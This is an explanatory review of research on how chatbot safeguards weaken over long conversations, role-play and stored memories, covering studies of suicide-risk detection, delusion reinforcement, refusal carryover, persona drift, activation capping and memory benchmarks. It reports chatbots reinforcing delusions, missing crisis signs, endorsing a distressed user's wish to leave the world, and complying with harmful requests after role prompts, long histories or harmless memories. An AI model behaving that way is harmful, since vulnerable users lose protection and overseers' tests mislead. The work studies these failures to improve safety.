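A history can also have too little effect on replies. In *Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots notice a crisis that emerges gradually. They wrote 12 sequences of five user messages. In eight, general unhappiness grew into an immediate risk of suicide by the fifth message. The other four described severe distress without suicidal intent.

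The researchers entered the messages into the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Doubao, a chatbot from the Chinese company ByteDance. They used three formats:

- In the isolated format, each message went into a new chat by itself.
- In the reconstructed format, each new chat began with all of the user's messages so far, along with an instruction to consider them together.
- In the continuous format, the messages formed one ordinary conversation, and the chatbot answered each in turn.

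Each format had 24 cases, one for each pairing of eight risk sequences with three chatbots. Human raters judged whether the chatbot directed the user to suitable real-world help by the latest point that a panel of experts considered acceptable. The raters did not know which chatbot had written each reply. The chatbots met this standard in 10 isolated cases, 21 reconstructed cases and 12 continuous cases. By the third message, they had already directed the user to suitable help in 11 reconstructed cases, but in only one isolated case and one continuous case.

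In the continuous conversations, the chatbots had received every disclosure that appeared in the reconstructed prompts. Five short messages take up little of a context window, so the product had no need to drop or summarise any of them. Yet in nine more cases, the chatbots acted on the disclosures in time only when someone had gathered them into a reconstructed prompt.

The chatbots did slightly better in the continuous conversations than with the isolated messages, by two cases, so Liu and colleagues did not find safeguard degradation on average. But the earlier messages should have made the chatbots much more alert, and they made almost no difference. This is missed accumulation, and a test that compared only the isolated and continuous formats would not have detected it.

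The reconstructed format also had the advantage of telling the chatbot that all the statements came from one person and that it should consider them all. It left out the chatbot's earlier replies, which may have set a mild tone for later ones in the continuous format. Liu and colleagues say they can't tell which of these differences mattered. Some of the improvement may also have come from a general readiness to see suicide risk. In the sequences without suicidal intent, the chatbots wrongly recognised suicide risk in 21.7% of reconstructed replies, compared with 18.3% of continuous and 11.7% of isolated ones, but these differences are uncertain because there were only four such sequences.

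The average also combines very different results from different chatbots. Out of eight cases each, Doubao succeeded in seven fewer continuous conversations than reconstructed ones, Gemini in three fewer, and ChatGPT in one more. So ChatGPT, which was running GPT-5.6 Sol at the time, showed no sign of losing track of what the user had said.

However, ChatGPT had little to keep track of, because the last reply in each conversation followed only four exchanges. Microsoft allowed the same number before a Bing user's final question in February 2023, and even the shortest baseline in *DelusionEval* usually had more. Five messages are enough to test whether a chatbot connects one statement with another, but too few to build up a shared belief, a pet name or a habit of agreement, so we can't infer from ChatGPT's result how it would answer the three-hundredth message. The user's messages were also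 fixed in advance, so when a chatbot did ask about safety, the next message didn't answer the question.

### Content and length

Adding more of a delusional conversation makes the history both longer and stranger. Nicholls and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't separate the effects of these two changes, and they doubt that an equally long but ordinary conversation would have done the same harm.

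Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delusion*, varied the content of conversations while keeping their length constant. A language model played 30 fictional users, based on 40 reported cases, in 16-turn conversations. Each user had two equally distressed versions, one of which was also delusional. Both versions began with the same calm messages and expressed thoughts of harming themselves or someone else in the last four turns. A second language model graded the replies of six chatbot models, and its safety grades agreed well with those of human annotators.

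Some models responded very differently depending on the content of the conversation. OLMo-3-7B, a small model with freely downloadable weights, directed the user to help at least once in the last four turns in 66% of the conversations without a delusion, but in only 22% of those with one. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the share fell from 37% to 11%. GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama-3.3-70B intervened more often when the user was delusional. The conversations were equally long, so length can't explain these differences.

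The weaker models did detect that something was wrong. When told to assess the user's distress before replying, they reported at least moderate distress in 88% to 99% of the final delusional turns, close to the rate without delusions. They had the information they needed, as in the five-message test, but often did not intervene.

Aquilina and colleagues also looked at runs of replies in which the chatbot accepted the user's premises. In the delusional conversations, longer runs went with fewer interventions (a correlation of −0.44, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). In conversations without delusions, longer runs went with slightly more interventions (+0.26). The researchers propose that every unchallenged claim adds to a "narrative debt" that makes it harder for the chatbot to intervene later. If they are right, the number of messages matters mainly because it limits how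 much of this debt can build up. But the correlation can't establish this, because a model that is bad at recognising delusions would both accept more premises and intervene less, even if earlier replies had no influence on later ones.

These figures also don't isolate the effect of history, because the delusion ran through the final messages as well as the earlier ones, so the request changed along with the history. To measure D(h), the researchers would have had to end both versions with the same message. Their experiment does show that 16 turns can be dangerous with some models when the content is bad enough. How quickly the user's distress grew within those 16 turns had no detectable effect on average.

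### Testing the model or testing the app

Most of this evidence comes from models that researchers accessed through a programming interface (API) rather than the consumer app. Nearly all researchers do this because it is faster and cheaper.

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, checked how much this matters. The Princeton-led team wrote 14 scenarios in which a language model played users with conspiracy theories, manic ideas or scientific theories of their own. They ran each scenario for 20 turns with both ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, once through the API and once in the app, where research assistants copied every message across by hand. Two research assistants then graded each reply in the 56 conversations for behaviours such as flattery, reinforcing delusions, pushing back and referring the user to help.

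ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the app. It almost never referred users to outside help through the API, but did so 40 times as often in the app. ChatGPT-5 differed less and behaved somewhat worse in the app, so no single correction could turn API results into estimates for the app. When the researchers retested one API endpoint two months later, under the same model name, its behaviour had reversed.

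Their graders found that, in the app, ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 referred users to help about equally often over whole conversations, but ChatGPT-4o's referrals started high and peaked at the fourth turn. This resembles OpenAI's own description of a chatbot that mentions a hotline early on and does worse later. However, the user's messages also changed from turn to turn, so this pattern alone does not show degradation.

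Both of the long replay tests used an API. Their comparisons between short and long histories still have some value because the model had the same setup each time, but the effect could be larger or smaller in a real product. A system prompt might keep a model steady over hundreds of messages, or its influence might fade too.

### A general weakness or a defect of particular models?

Nicholls and colleagues conclude that chatbots' reinforcement of delusions is a preventable failure, because two of the five models they tested resisted a history that led the other three to reinforce delusions. Moore and colleagues give a reason to be less optimistic. GPT-5.4, a later model than GPT-5.2 from the same company, was among the best in their test at discouraging harm, but it still became less likely to do so as the history grew.

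The five experiments differ in almost every respect that could matter:

| Study | User | Source of the earlier replies | Longest history | Graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore and colleagues | 18 real people | Mostly GPT-4o | Up to 20 messages plus 400 more | GPT-5.1 |
| Nicholls and colleagues | One user played by a researcher | GPT-5 Instant | 116 turns | People |
| Liu and colleagues | Fixed messages in eight risk sequences | The chatbot under test | Four exchanges | People |
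| Aquilina and colleagues | 30 simulated users | The model under test | 16 turns | A language model |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Simulated users in 14 scenarios | The model under test | 20 turns | People and GPT-5 |

The tests of OpenAI's models may disagree partly because they started from different points. Nicholls and colleagues compared a long history with none, while Moore and colleagues compared a long history with a short one. Both results could be correct if a model becomes more careful over the first 50 messages, as signs accumulate that the user is in trouble, and then less careful over the next 300. Claude's safety score followed this pattern, rising and then falling, but the fall was too small to count as proof. Sending the same test messages to one model after histories of 0, 20, 100 and 400 messages would show whether the pattern is real.

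Lee may also have been an easy patient to recognise, because he has one central delusion that develops in order and his test messages contain textbook symptoms, such as the belief that the chatbot is placing thoughts in his mind. A developer preparing a model for such cases would probably write something similar. The real transcripts from Moore and colleagues are messier. One user is reading a novel by Isaac Asimov and sees the chatbot in its robot, and another announces 30 days of sobriety. A safeguard that works on Lee might not work on them. Neither test shows how often degradation happens in ordinary use, because Lee's dialogue is a single story and the real transcripts come from 18 people who approached researchers after a chatbot had harmed them, who are not typical users.

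The choice between human and automated graders probably matters less. When Kirgis and colleagues compared them, GPT-5 agreed with each research assistant more closely than the assistants agreed with each other, and the main results were the same whichever grader they used. Random grading errors usually make a difference look smaller than it is. But in *DelusionEval*, GPT-5.1 read the whole history before grading each reply, so in the long condition the grader also had hundreds of extra messages in its context window. If long histories affect models' judgment, they could have affected the grader's. The people who coded Lee's conversations could also be biased, because they knew how much history the model had received, though not which model had written each reply.

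Differences between models are much larger than the measured effect of length. With short histories, the models in *DelusionEval* discouraged self-harm in anywhere from 5.7% to 71.1% of replies, while 350 extra messages lowered GPT-5.4's rate by about 11 percentage points. GPT-5.4 with a long history was still safer on this measure than most of the others with a short one. Newer or larger models sometimes did worse. GPT-4o gave delusional replies more often than the older GPT-4 Turbo, and Gemini 2.5 Pro more often than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

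The history influenced every model, and even Claude's tone grew warmer as Lee's attachment deepened. Whether this influence makes replies less safe depends heavily on the model. Training can reverse the effect for some histories, so language models do not inevitably become less safe. But GPT-5.4's results suggest that a model can look very safe in short tests and still lose some of its protective behaviour over several hundred messages. Moore and colleagues did not run their length test on the models that handled Lee well, so those models may have the same problem.

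How far these results can be trusted depends on the replayed-history method. Keeping the history fixed allows a fair comparison between two models or two conversation lengths, but the tested model has to continue from replies it did not write. Claude might never have adopted the name Anima in its own replies, in which case its replies after turn 116 respond to a situation that would not have arisen. Such situations do sometimes arise in practice, though, because a company can replace the model behind an app in the middle of someone's long conversation, and the new model then continues from the old one's replies.

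Replay can also make models look safer than they are. When Moore and colleagues gave GPT-4o the old transcripts, it produced delusional replies 50.3% of the time, compared with 86.2% in the original chats, most of which were also with GPT-4o. Some of that drop was inevitable because the researchers had selected stretches where the original chatbot behaved badly, and since replies depend partly on chance, a second attempt would tend to look better. But Moore and colleagues point out that the replay also lacked the app's system prompt and any memory of other conversations, which may have made the original replies worse. Removing identifying details left some odd names and titles in the text, which could have helped a model detect that it was being tested.

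Letting each model write its own side of the conversation avoids these problems but makes the effect of length impossible to isolate. A careful model will challenge a false belief early, which benefits the user, but the conversation may then never become dangerous, and later turns test the model's safeguards less. Tests of this kind also found that some models stayed safer than others. ChatGPT's safeguards held up over Liu and colleagues' five messages, as did those of GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 over 16 turns. These conversations are far shorter than the ones that lawyers and families describe. OpenAI's tests of extended conversations could help fill the gap, and the company also has the real chats to compare them with.

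## Why would a model trained to refuse stop refusing?

A model's trained numbers stay the same throughout a conversation, so whatever weakens a refusal has to reach the model through the text it reads. This could happen because the model treats the conversation as a set of examples to follow, because the instructions at the start lose influence as text piles up after them, or because the model slips out of its trained assistant character. (With memory, there is also intent legitimation, in which remembered facts make a harmful request look innocent.)

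These explanations lead to different predictions. If the model is following examples in the conversation, a history full of refusals should make it stricter. If its instructions lose influence, it should fall back on its training. If its character drifts, habits unrelated to danger should change along with its refusals.

### Earlier replies as examples

Language models can pick up a pattern from the text they are given without further training, which researchers call in-context learning. If a model reads three English words, each followed by its French translation, and then a fourth English word, it will usually supply the French. A chatbot's earlier replies in a conversation also form a pattern, so after it has given in to five requests, giving in to a sixth is a natural continuation of the text.

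In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly each reply depends on the previous one. They gave three fairly small open models a series of questions, ordered so that neighbouring questions covered similar topics, and recorded whether each reply was a refusal. They modelled each conversation as a Markov chain, a process in which the chance of the next state depends only on the current one.

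On SORRY-Bench, a collection of requests for testing refusals, a model that had just refused did so again 90% of the time. A model that had just complied refused only 33% of the time. The carryover is the difference:

P(refuse | just refused) − P(refuse | just complied) = 0.90 − 0.33 = 0.57

The figure would be zero if the previous reply did not help predict the next one. It was 0.59 for a second set of harmful requests, 0.33 and 0.14 for sycophancy, and about 0.12 for factual errors. Refusal, and compliance with requests that a model might have refused, therefore persisted more than any other behaviour tested.

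Much of this carryover may occur because consecutive questions are on the same topic, though. A model that refuses one question about weapons will probably refuse the next, even if the first refusal has no influence on it. The carryover largely disappeared when the researchers shuffled the topics, which fits either explanation.

A better test kept the question fixed and varied whether the model had refused or complied just before. In Llama 3.1 8B, an earlier refusal raised the chance of another by about 17 percentage points on SORRY-Bench and 5 points on the other set. These smaller figures come closer to measuring safeguard degradation. But they cover only questions the model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, so the questions it always refused might be unaffected.

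In a Markov chain, the effect of a single concession shrinks by the same factor at every turn. Even with the larger carryover of 0.57, the effect would be 57 percentage points after one turn, 32 after two, 11 after four and 3 after six. Simhi and colleagues found that replies from two and three turns back still had some influence of their own, so the real decline is probably slower. But the refusal rate should still level off. If it keeps falling over hundreds of messages, something else must keep producing concessions.

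There is less evidence from commercial models. Simhi and colleagues found some carryover of sycophancy in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 when users suggested correct answers (0.23 and 0.40), but almost none when users suggested wrong ones. They did not test refusals in these models because the companies' filters could have interfered.

Copying earlier replies can't explain everything. GPT-5.4 became less protective with a longer history even after Moore and colleagues accounted for how often the same behaviour had appeared in earlier replies. In the experiment with Lee, the fictional man who believed he lived in a simulation, all five models read the same bad replies, yet two became more careful.

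### Fading instructions

Models can quickly stop following their instructions. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of Meta's Llama 2 70B talk to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own system prompt, such as an instruction to always reply in French. At each round, the researchers replaced the partner's message with a test question and used a program to check whether the reply still followed the instruction. Across 200 pairs of system prompts, the models followed their own instructions less and less. They also began to follow their partner's instructions, which they could only have picked up from the partner's messages, so the results reflect some imitation as well as the instructions' fading influence.

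The proposed cause is attention, the part of a language model that decides how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. The weights in each attention calculation add up to 1, so every new token competes with the old ones. If the model spread its attention evenly, a system prompt of P tokens followed by t tokens of conversation would receive

P / (P + t)

of the total. A 500-token prompt would get half the attention after 500 tokens of conversation, but only 1% after 50,000.

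Li and colleagues found a less regular pattern when they tracked attention in a smaller Llama model. The share of attention on the system prompt stayed nearly level while the chatbot wrote a reply, then fell sharply between turns. They called attention decay a hypothesis for why obedience declines, because they had shown only that attention and obedience fell together.

Xiang (2026) tested the causal link more directly in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*. Xiang put the same text after two different prompts and compared the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. In most layers of trained models, the difference between the two sets of activations shrank roughly in proportion to t^(−α), where t is the length of the text and α was about 0.55 to 0.7. Ten times as much text left only 20% to 28% of the difference. Increasing attention to the prompt stopped or reversed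 this loss, so attention was a cause of it in these models. But the prompts were about a sentence long, the texts ran to only about 2,000 tokens, and the main results came from small models. In conversations of several turns, the same intervention showed only a trend toward better instruction-following.

Even if instructions fade, this doesn't explain why a trained refusal would weaken. The refusal comes from training, so a model that stops following its system prompt should move back toward its trained behaviour. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in *Persistent Personas?*. They told seven models to play characters such as the vampire Lestat de Lioncourt and the computer HAL 9000, then kept each conversation going for more than 100 rounds. At ten points, they inserted test questions, some harmful. At first, the models in character answered more of the harmful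 questions than the same models without a character. As the conversations went on, the models stayed in character less and refused more.

A long history made these models safer, but it consisted of harmless conversation. The simulated users asked about the character's favourite books or wanted help planning a trip to Lyon, so the history contained no distressed user and few, if any, unsafe replies for the models to copy.

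If a system prompt loses its influence over a long chat, the protection it adds could be lost too. This is more dangerous when the prompt provides much of the model's protection, as it did for Claude Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's self-harm tests.

An instruction can also disappear completely, and this can easily be mistaken for fading. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, investigated Paul, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. After a series of automated check-in messages, the agent began to refer to Paul as someone else. Fraile Navarro first suspected that the repetition had weakened the character. But in 46 tests that sent the character's instructions with every message, the failure never happened. The cause was a software fault that sent the instructions when a session started but left them out of later turns.

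When Fraile Navarro reproduced the fault, the agent failed in 37 of 40 sessions. One check-in message was as harmful as fifteen. Fraile Navarro tried restoring the instructions in ten sessions, and this fixed all of them. But after a friendly exchange with a person, the agent stayed in character in all 20 tests even without the instructions, so the conversation could keep it in character for a while. A user couldn't diagnose the fault from the transcript, because the transcript doesn't include the system prompt. These sessions were too short to show whether instructions lose their effect over hundreds of messages.

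Repeating a model's instructions reduces drift but doesn't eliminate it, which suggests that distance from the instructions is not the whole problem. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play students with ADHD in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. Re-sending the full description of the student reduced drift by 35% to 38%, and a two-sentence reminder reduced it by 22% to 27%. The biggest reduction, 87%, came from a second model that compared the recent replies with the intended behaviour and wrote a specific correction.

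The repeated description was visible for only one reply at a time, so keeping it visible permanently might have worked better. Still, correcting recent behaviour helped much more than repeating the instructions. That would be surprising if the models' only problem were losing track of their assigned role.

### The Assistant Axis

A chatbot doesn't need a system prompt to have a character. A model learns to imitate many kinds of speaker from its first, enormous body of training text, and later training teaches it to answer as one of them, a helpful assistant. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for that character inside three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They did this in four steps:

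1. They told each model to play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a jester and a ghost. Each role had five versions of its system prompt and 240 questions, for 1,200 replies.
2. They recorded the model's activations while it wrote, kept the replies that fitted the role, and averaged their activations. The average is called a role vector, and it is a long list of numbers.
3. They calculated the same kind of average for replies in which the model behaved normally.
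4. They subtracted the average of the role vectors from the normal one. The result is a direction in the space of possible activations, which they named the Assistant Axis.

To place a new reply on the axis, the researchers multiplied its average activations by the matching numbers in the axis and added the results. A high total means the model's internal state resembles its normal assistant state.

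The direction doesn't seem to be an artifact of the method. A separate statistical analysis found that the role vectors varied most along nearly the same direction. Reviewers and consultants were near one end, ghosts and bards were near the other, and all three models arranged the roles in much the same way.

Changing the activations also changed the models' behaviour. When the researchers pushed Qwen away from the assistant end of the axis, told it to play a debugger and asked its name, it called itself Alex Carter and claimed more than a decade of experience. When pushed further, models often became mystical or theatrical. In models that had only been through the first stage of training, pushing towards the assistant end encouraged descriptions of helpful people such as therapists and consultants. The assistant therefore seems to be built partly from human characters in the training text.

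Lu and colleagues then had other AI models play users in four kinds of conversation, with 100 conversations of up to 15 turns for each kind. The tested models stayed within their normal range during coding and writing help but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Emotional disclosures, demands to describe inner experience and requests for a particular literary voice tended to move them away from that range, while technical questions and well-defined tasks kept them within it.

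A change of character isn't necessarily dangerous, so the researchers tested whether it made harmful replies more common. They combined the 275 roles with ten harmless questions to create 2,750 opening exchanges, then tried each of 440 harmful requests separately after every opening. The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the second reply was harmful, with a correlation (r) of 0.39 to 0.52. Position therefore accounted for about 15% to 27% of the variation in how often replies were harmful (r²). The role also mattered, as an angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies.

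This correlation comes from roles that the researchers assigned in the first turn, so it doesn't show how often a model becomes harmful after drifting there over a long conversation.

### Activation capping as a causal test

A correlation can't show that leaving the assistant's normal range causes harmful replies. Lu and colleagues tested this with activation capping, which stops a model from moving too far along the axis. At each token, the program updates the activations h by the rule

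h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

where v is the axis, scaled to length 1, h·v is the model's position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed.

Suppose the activations are only two numbers, h = (2, 5), the axis is v = (1, 0), and the limit is τ = 4. The model's position on the axis is 2, which is 2 below the limit, so the minimum in the formula is −2. Subtracting −2 times v from h gives (4, 5). This raises the position to the limit without changing the second number, which is unrelated to the axis. If the position had been 6, the minimum would have been 0 and the rule would have changed nothing.

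The researchers capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They tested the method on prompts that told the model to adopt a character likely to comply with a harmful request. Capping reduced the number of harmful replies by nearly 60% and did not noticeably lower the models' scores in mathematics, general knowledge, instruction-following or emotional intelligence.

This is good evidence that the internal state affects safety, because the researchers changed the activations and left the prompts alone. However, the prompts were deliberate attacks, and for more natural conversations Lu and colleagues offer a few case studies. In one, a simulated user became attached to Llama, which eventually endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, Llama recognised that the user was in serious distress. In another, Qwen promised an increasingly isolated user that it would always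 be there, whereas the capped version suggested contact with other people. These examples show that capping can help in such conversations, but they don't measure how often it would.

### Does drift build up, or does the latest message decide?

Lu and colleagues also tried to predict where a model's next reply would fall on the axis from the user's latest message alone, using numerical summaries of the meaning of 15,000 messages. The predictions accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the replies' positions (R² of 0.53 to 0.77). The same summaries accounted for only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply (R² of 0.10).

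That is some evidence against the idea of drift. If each emotional message pushed the model a little further from its previous position, the message should help predict how far the model moves. The results suggest that each message largely determines the model's position regardless of where it was before, so a message about grief puts the model in one place and a question about code puts it in another.

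If that is right, the low R² for movement is expected. Movement is the new position minus the old one, and the old position depended on the previous message, which the prediction left out. If consecutive messages were unrelated, R² for movement would be about half of R² for position. People usually stay on a subject for several messages, which would lower R² for movement further.

Length might matter only because of what people say late in long conversations. People are more likely to reveal a plan to die, or to say that only the chatbot understands them, after weeks of talking than in their first message. Long conversations would then be more dangerous even if safeguards did not weaken, because the same final message would get an equally bad reply in a new chat.

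The R² figures don't establish this, however. Part of the prediction may come from telling coding apart from therapy, which wouldn't show whether the same sentence gets a worse reply at turn 15 than at turn 1 of a single therapy-like conversation. The latest message also reflects the earlier ones, because people write in response to what the chatbot has said. And the summaries left 23% to 47% of the variation in position unexplained.

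The experiment with Lee shows that the history can matter too, because GPT-4o gave much more dangerous answers to the same messages after the long dialogue than without it.

One of the case studies shows both influences. A user told Qwen to play an information broker who helped with insider trading, and it readily gave unethical advice. After the user asked several ordinary how-to questions, Qwen's position on the axis returned to the normal range. When the user then asked how to get a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the repeated attempts. Changing the subject had helped, but even in its normal range Qwen complied half the time, with the original role instruction and its earlier answers still in the context window.

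### Drift during ordinary work

*CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether emotional conversation is the only cause of drift, using 57 real work sessions, mostly programming. Its main comparison of 23 models used one session with 1,242 user turns, during which the coding agent took 9,643 steps.

The researchers copied this session at 12 points. In each copy, they told the model to set the coding aside and asked a short question, such as what its favourite programming language was. A judge model scored the reply from 0 to 3 for how closely it kept to the usual manner of an AI assistant. A model might say in a new chat that it has no preferences, but after the coding session it might choose Python and explain what it liked about the language.

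For comparison, the researchers asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of the same length. In 17 of the 23 models, the score was at least 0.30 points lower after the real session than after the filler. Claude Haiku 4.5 had one of the largest gaps, at 0.83.

This complicates the finding that coding keeps a model in its assistant character. Lu and colleagues measured activations while the models answered coding questions, but Ding and colleagues changed the subject and asked the model about itself. The real session and the filler were equally long and were followed by the same final question, so neither length alone nor the latest message can explain the gap.

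When Ding and colleagues extended the test to all 57 sessions, the shift was already present a tenth of the way through. It then declined slightly instead of building up as the word "drift" suggests. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects had a similar effect, so the exact order of events mattered little. Most of these tests gave the model a fixed amount of text at each point, which could have hidden an effect of total length, but the pattern was the same when the researchers supplied the full history.

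Summarising the conversation didn't noticeably reduce its effect on the model's manner either. Coding agents write such summaries automatically when a session outgrows the context window. Across 169 of them, the gap changed by an average of −0.03 points, within the range the researchers had decided in advance to treat as no meaningful change.

A short reminder, a scripted exchange of about 78 tokens, worked much better and restored nearly all the models to their usual manner. But the reminder included a statement that the model had no aesthetic preferences or opinions about the user, which practically supplied the answers to questions about its preferences. It also included an example of how to format a command. When the researchers tested other formatting rules, a reminder that didn't mention the assistant's character worked just as well. The exchange may only have prompted the models to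 follow instructions more carefully, so its success doesn't show that it restored a lost character.

One formatting test helps to separate imitation from fading. After the coding session, the researchers asked for a single command with no introduction, and four Claude models often added extra text. The instruction was in the latest message, so it couldn't have faded with distance. A Claude model had written the session, and these four models seemed to imitate its style.

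The size of the shift is uncertain. Claude Sonnet 5's average gap over all 57 sessions was 0.165 points using the main judge's scores, but across five judge models, some averages were above zero and others below. The differences between the tested models were more stable. In tests added in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20, GPT-6 had almost none, and Claude Fable 5.1 was in between.

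More importantly, the benchmark measures how a model presents itself rather than how safe it is. Choosing a favourite programming language is harmless, and Ding and colleagues did not test whether the same models became more willing to give dangerous help. Their results show that ordinary work can change a model's self-presentation, which is only one part of what people mean by a safeguard weakening.

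### Where long conversations settle

Several of these results suggest that models settle into a pattern instead of declining indefinitely. *Drift No More?* (2025) gives a mathematical version of this idea. It measures how far a model's replies differ from those of a reference model that keeps to the goal of the conversation, and treats the difference as a bounded random process. Under fairly mild assumptions, the difference ends up fluctuating around a stable level. But the theory is about losing track of relevant information, which a model could do without abandoning its safety rules.

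A related idea is the attractor, a state that a system tends to move toward from many different starting points. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, looked for attractors in 20-turn debates between language models on 20 controversial topics. They converted each reply into a numerical summary of its meaning. When two copies of the same model debated, their summaries started close to those of other pairs but ended in a region characteristic of that model. The same thing happened when the researchers assigned no sides and just asked the models to discuss the topic.

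When different models debated, each moved toward its partner's usual region, though by different amounts, so where a conversation ends up depends on both participants. Claude Haiku drew its partners strongly toward its own habits, such as commenting on the discussion itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was especially easy to influence.

Ko and Geiping also describe a stranger example from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4, in which two copies of the model talked to each other. In more than 90% of these conversations, the copies moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges made up largely of symbols. One proposed explanation is that each copy returned a slightly stronger version of the other's tone.

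None of these conversations had a human user, and an attractor isn't necessarily unsafe. In the 100-round dialogues, the models drifted out of character toward their trained defaults and refused more of the harmful requests. Identifying an attractor also doesn't explain why conversations tend toward it, since either following examples or slipping out of character could produce one.

### Which explanations the evidence separates

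Fading instructions are the easiest explanation to separate from the others. GPT-5.4 became less protective in replayed conversations that did not include ChatGPT's system prompt, so the fading of that prompt can't have caused the decline. Fading could still add to the problem in the products people use.

The content of a conversation, and not just its length, affects a model's manner, because meaningless filler did not have the same effect as a real session. It is less clear whether length or content weakens safety, because Moore and colleagues lengthened the history only with more of the same delusional conversations, never with harmless text.

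Following examples and slipping out of character are much harder to tell apart, because the same replies can cause both. If a chatbot has declared its love twenty times, those declarations are examples to copy, and they also indicate what kind of character is speaking. Moore and colleagues saw something like this in the written reasoning of the model Qwen3.5-397B, which often justified its replies by treating the conversation as fiction or role play. In one case, it wrote that it shouldn't claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but that within the story the user's love made it "alive". Here the model drew its character from the conversation history, though written reasoning doesn't always reveal what produced a reply.

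The internal measurements don't distinguish between the two explanations either. Simhi and colleagues found that behaviours with stronger carryover also had more widely separated activations. In the three models they examined, the average activations for refusing and complying were 34 to 67 degrees apart, compared with 6 to 14 degrees for correct and incorrect answers. The model may therefore follow examples by moving into a different internal state, in which case the two explanations describe the same process at different levels.

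Activation capping could help test this, but the case studies applied it from the beginning of each conversation. This changed the early replies as well as the last one, so the model also had better examples to follow by the end. A more informative experiment would keep the bad history unchanged and cap only the final reply. If the model then refused, its internal state at that moment would be the deciding factor. If it still complied, the examples would probably be influencing it in some other way.

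Outside researchers can run that experiment only on models whose internal numbers they can access. Lu and colleagues note that none of the three models they studied was a frontier model. GPT-5.4 showed the clearest measured decline over hundreds of messages, and OpenAI could run the experiment on it, but outside researchers can't.

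## What does remembering the user add?

When long Bing chats went wrong in 2023, Microsoft made users start a new topic with the earlier text cleared. Memory weakens that remedy, because a new chat can begin with information from old ones. Memory also makes it easier to measure how safeguards weaken, because researchers can supply or withhold a user's memories while keeping the request the same.

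### How a fact reaches a later chat

A memory system has to extract, store, retrieve and insert information. Suppose someone asks for cheap recipes and mentions having lost their job. A language model reads the conversation and writes a short statement, such as "The user is unemployed". *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT may do this after each message, while Claude does it at the end of a session.

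The system stores the statement, often as plain text, and some systems add dates, labels or links between facts. When the user starts a new chat, the program either supplies every stored statement or searches for the ones closest in meaning to the new message. It then inserts them into the prompt. In the simplest design, the model's input is

p = [M ‖ q]

where M is the list of memories, q is the new message and ‖ joins two pieces of text. System prompts that people have extracted from commercial chatbots suggest that most of them insert a fixed set of memories at the start of each chat, though ChatGPT can also search past material.

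The relationship therefore continues through a small amount of saved text, separated from the conversation it came from. A remark that a user made on a bad day, and that the chatbot questioned at the time, can reappear months later as a statement of fact. To remove it, the user has to delete the memory or turn the feature off, since closing the chat leaves it in place.

Retrieval can also return facts of little use. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows what five memory systems returned when a fictional user, Audrey, wrote that she wanted to end her life. MemOS returned her plans to go hiking with her dogs and her idea of getting plants for her home. LDAgent's results included her recovery from a knee injury and the jewellery she made from recycled materials. These facts surround her message with signs of an ordinary, contented life, though none of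 them is a reason to be less careful with her.

### Harmless facts and harmful requests

In intent legitimation, harmless memories make a harmful request look innocent. In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, a user asks how to alter a pottery kiln so that it can melt identifying marks off metal. GPT-4o-mini refused when it had no memories of the user, but with memories of the user's hiking, cycling and camping, it treated the request as an interesting project and began suggesting modifications.

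Their benchmark, PS-Bench, measures how often this happens. It has ten fictional users with long histories of harmless conversation about work, hobbies and plans. Its 750 harmful requests, most of them from existing safety tests, cover categories that include self-harm, medical advice and hate speech. Each model answered the same requests with no memories and with three memories that a memory system had selected. An automatic judge counted a reply as harmful if it accepted the premise of the request and gave details that could help someone do harm. The judge agreed with human reviewers on 96.3% of 160 sampled replies.

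The average rate of harmful replies rose in all 25 combinations of five models and five memory systems. These are the results with LDAgent:

| Model | No memories | Three memories | Increase in percentage points | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.00% | 30.93% | 21.93 | 243.7% |
| GPT-4o | 14.50% | 28.55% | 14.05 | 96.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.75% | 23.00% | 11.25 | 95.7% |
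| Qwen3-8B | 8.63% | 15.28% | 6.65 | 77.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.13% | 28.05% | 4.92 | 21.3% |

DeepSeek's rate rose from 9.00% to 30.93%, an increase of 21.93 percentage points, or 243.7% of the starting rate. The smallest increase in the test came from GPT-4o-mini with the memory system Mem0, which rose from 23.13% to 26.79%. That is 3.66 points, or 15.8% of the starting rate. DeepSeek's increase is therefore about 15 times as large as GPT-4o-mini's in relative terms, but six times as large in percentage points. The percentage points correspond to D(h), the extra risk that a history adds to a request.

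Without memories, GPT-4o-mini was already the least safe of the five models, so its increase was small partly because it had less room to get worse. DeepSeek started out 14 points safer than GPT-4o-mini, but with LDAgent it was about 3 points less safe. On self-harm requests, DeepSeek's rate rose from 1.0% to 30.8%.

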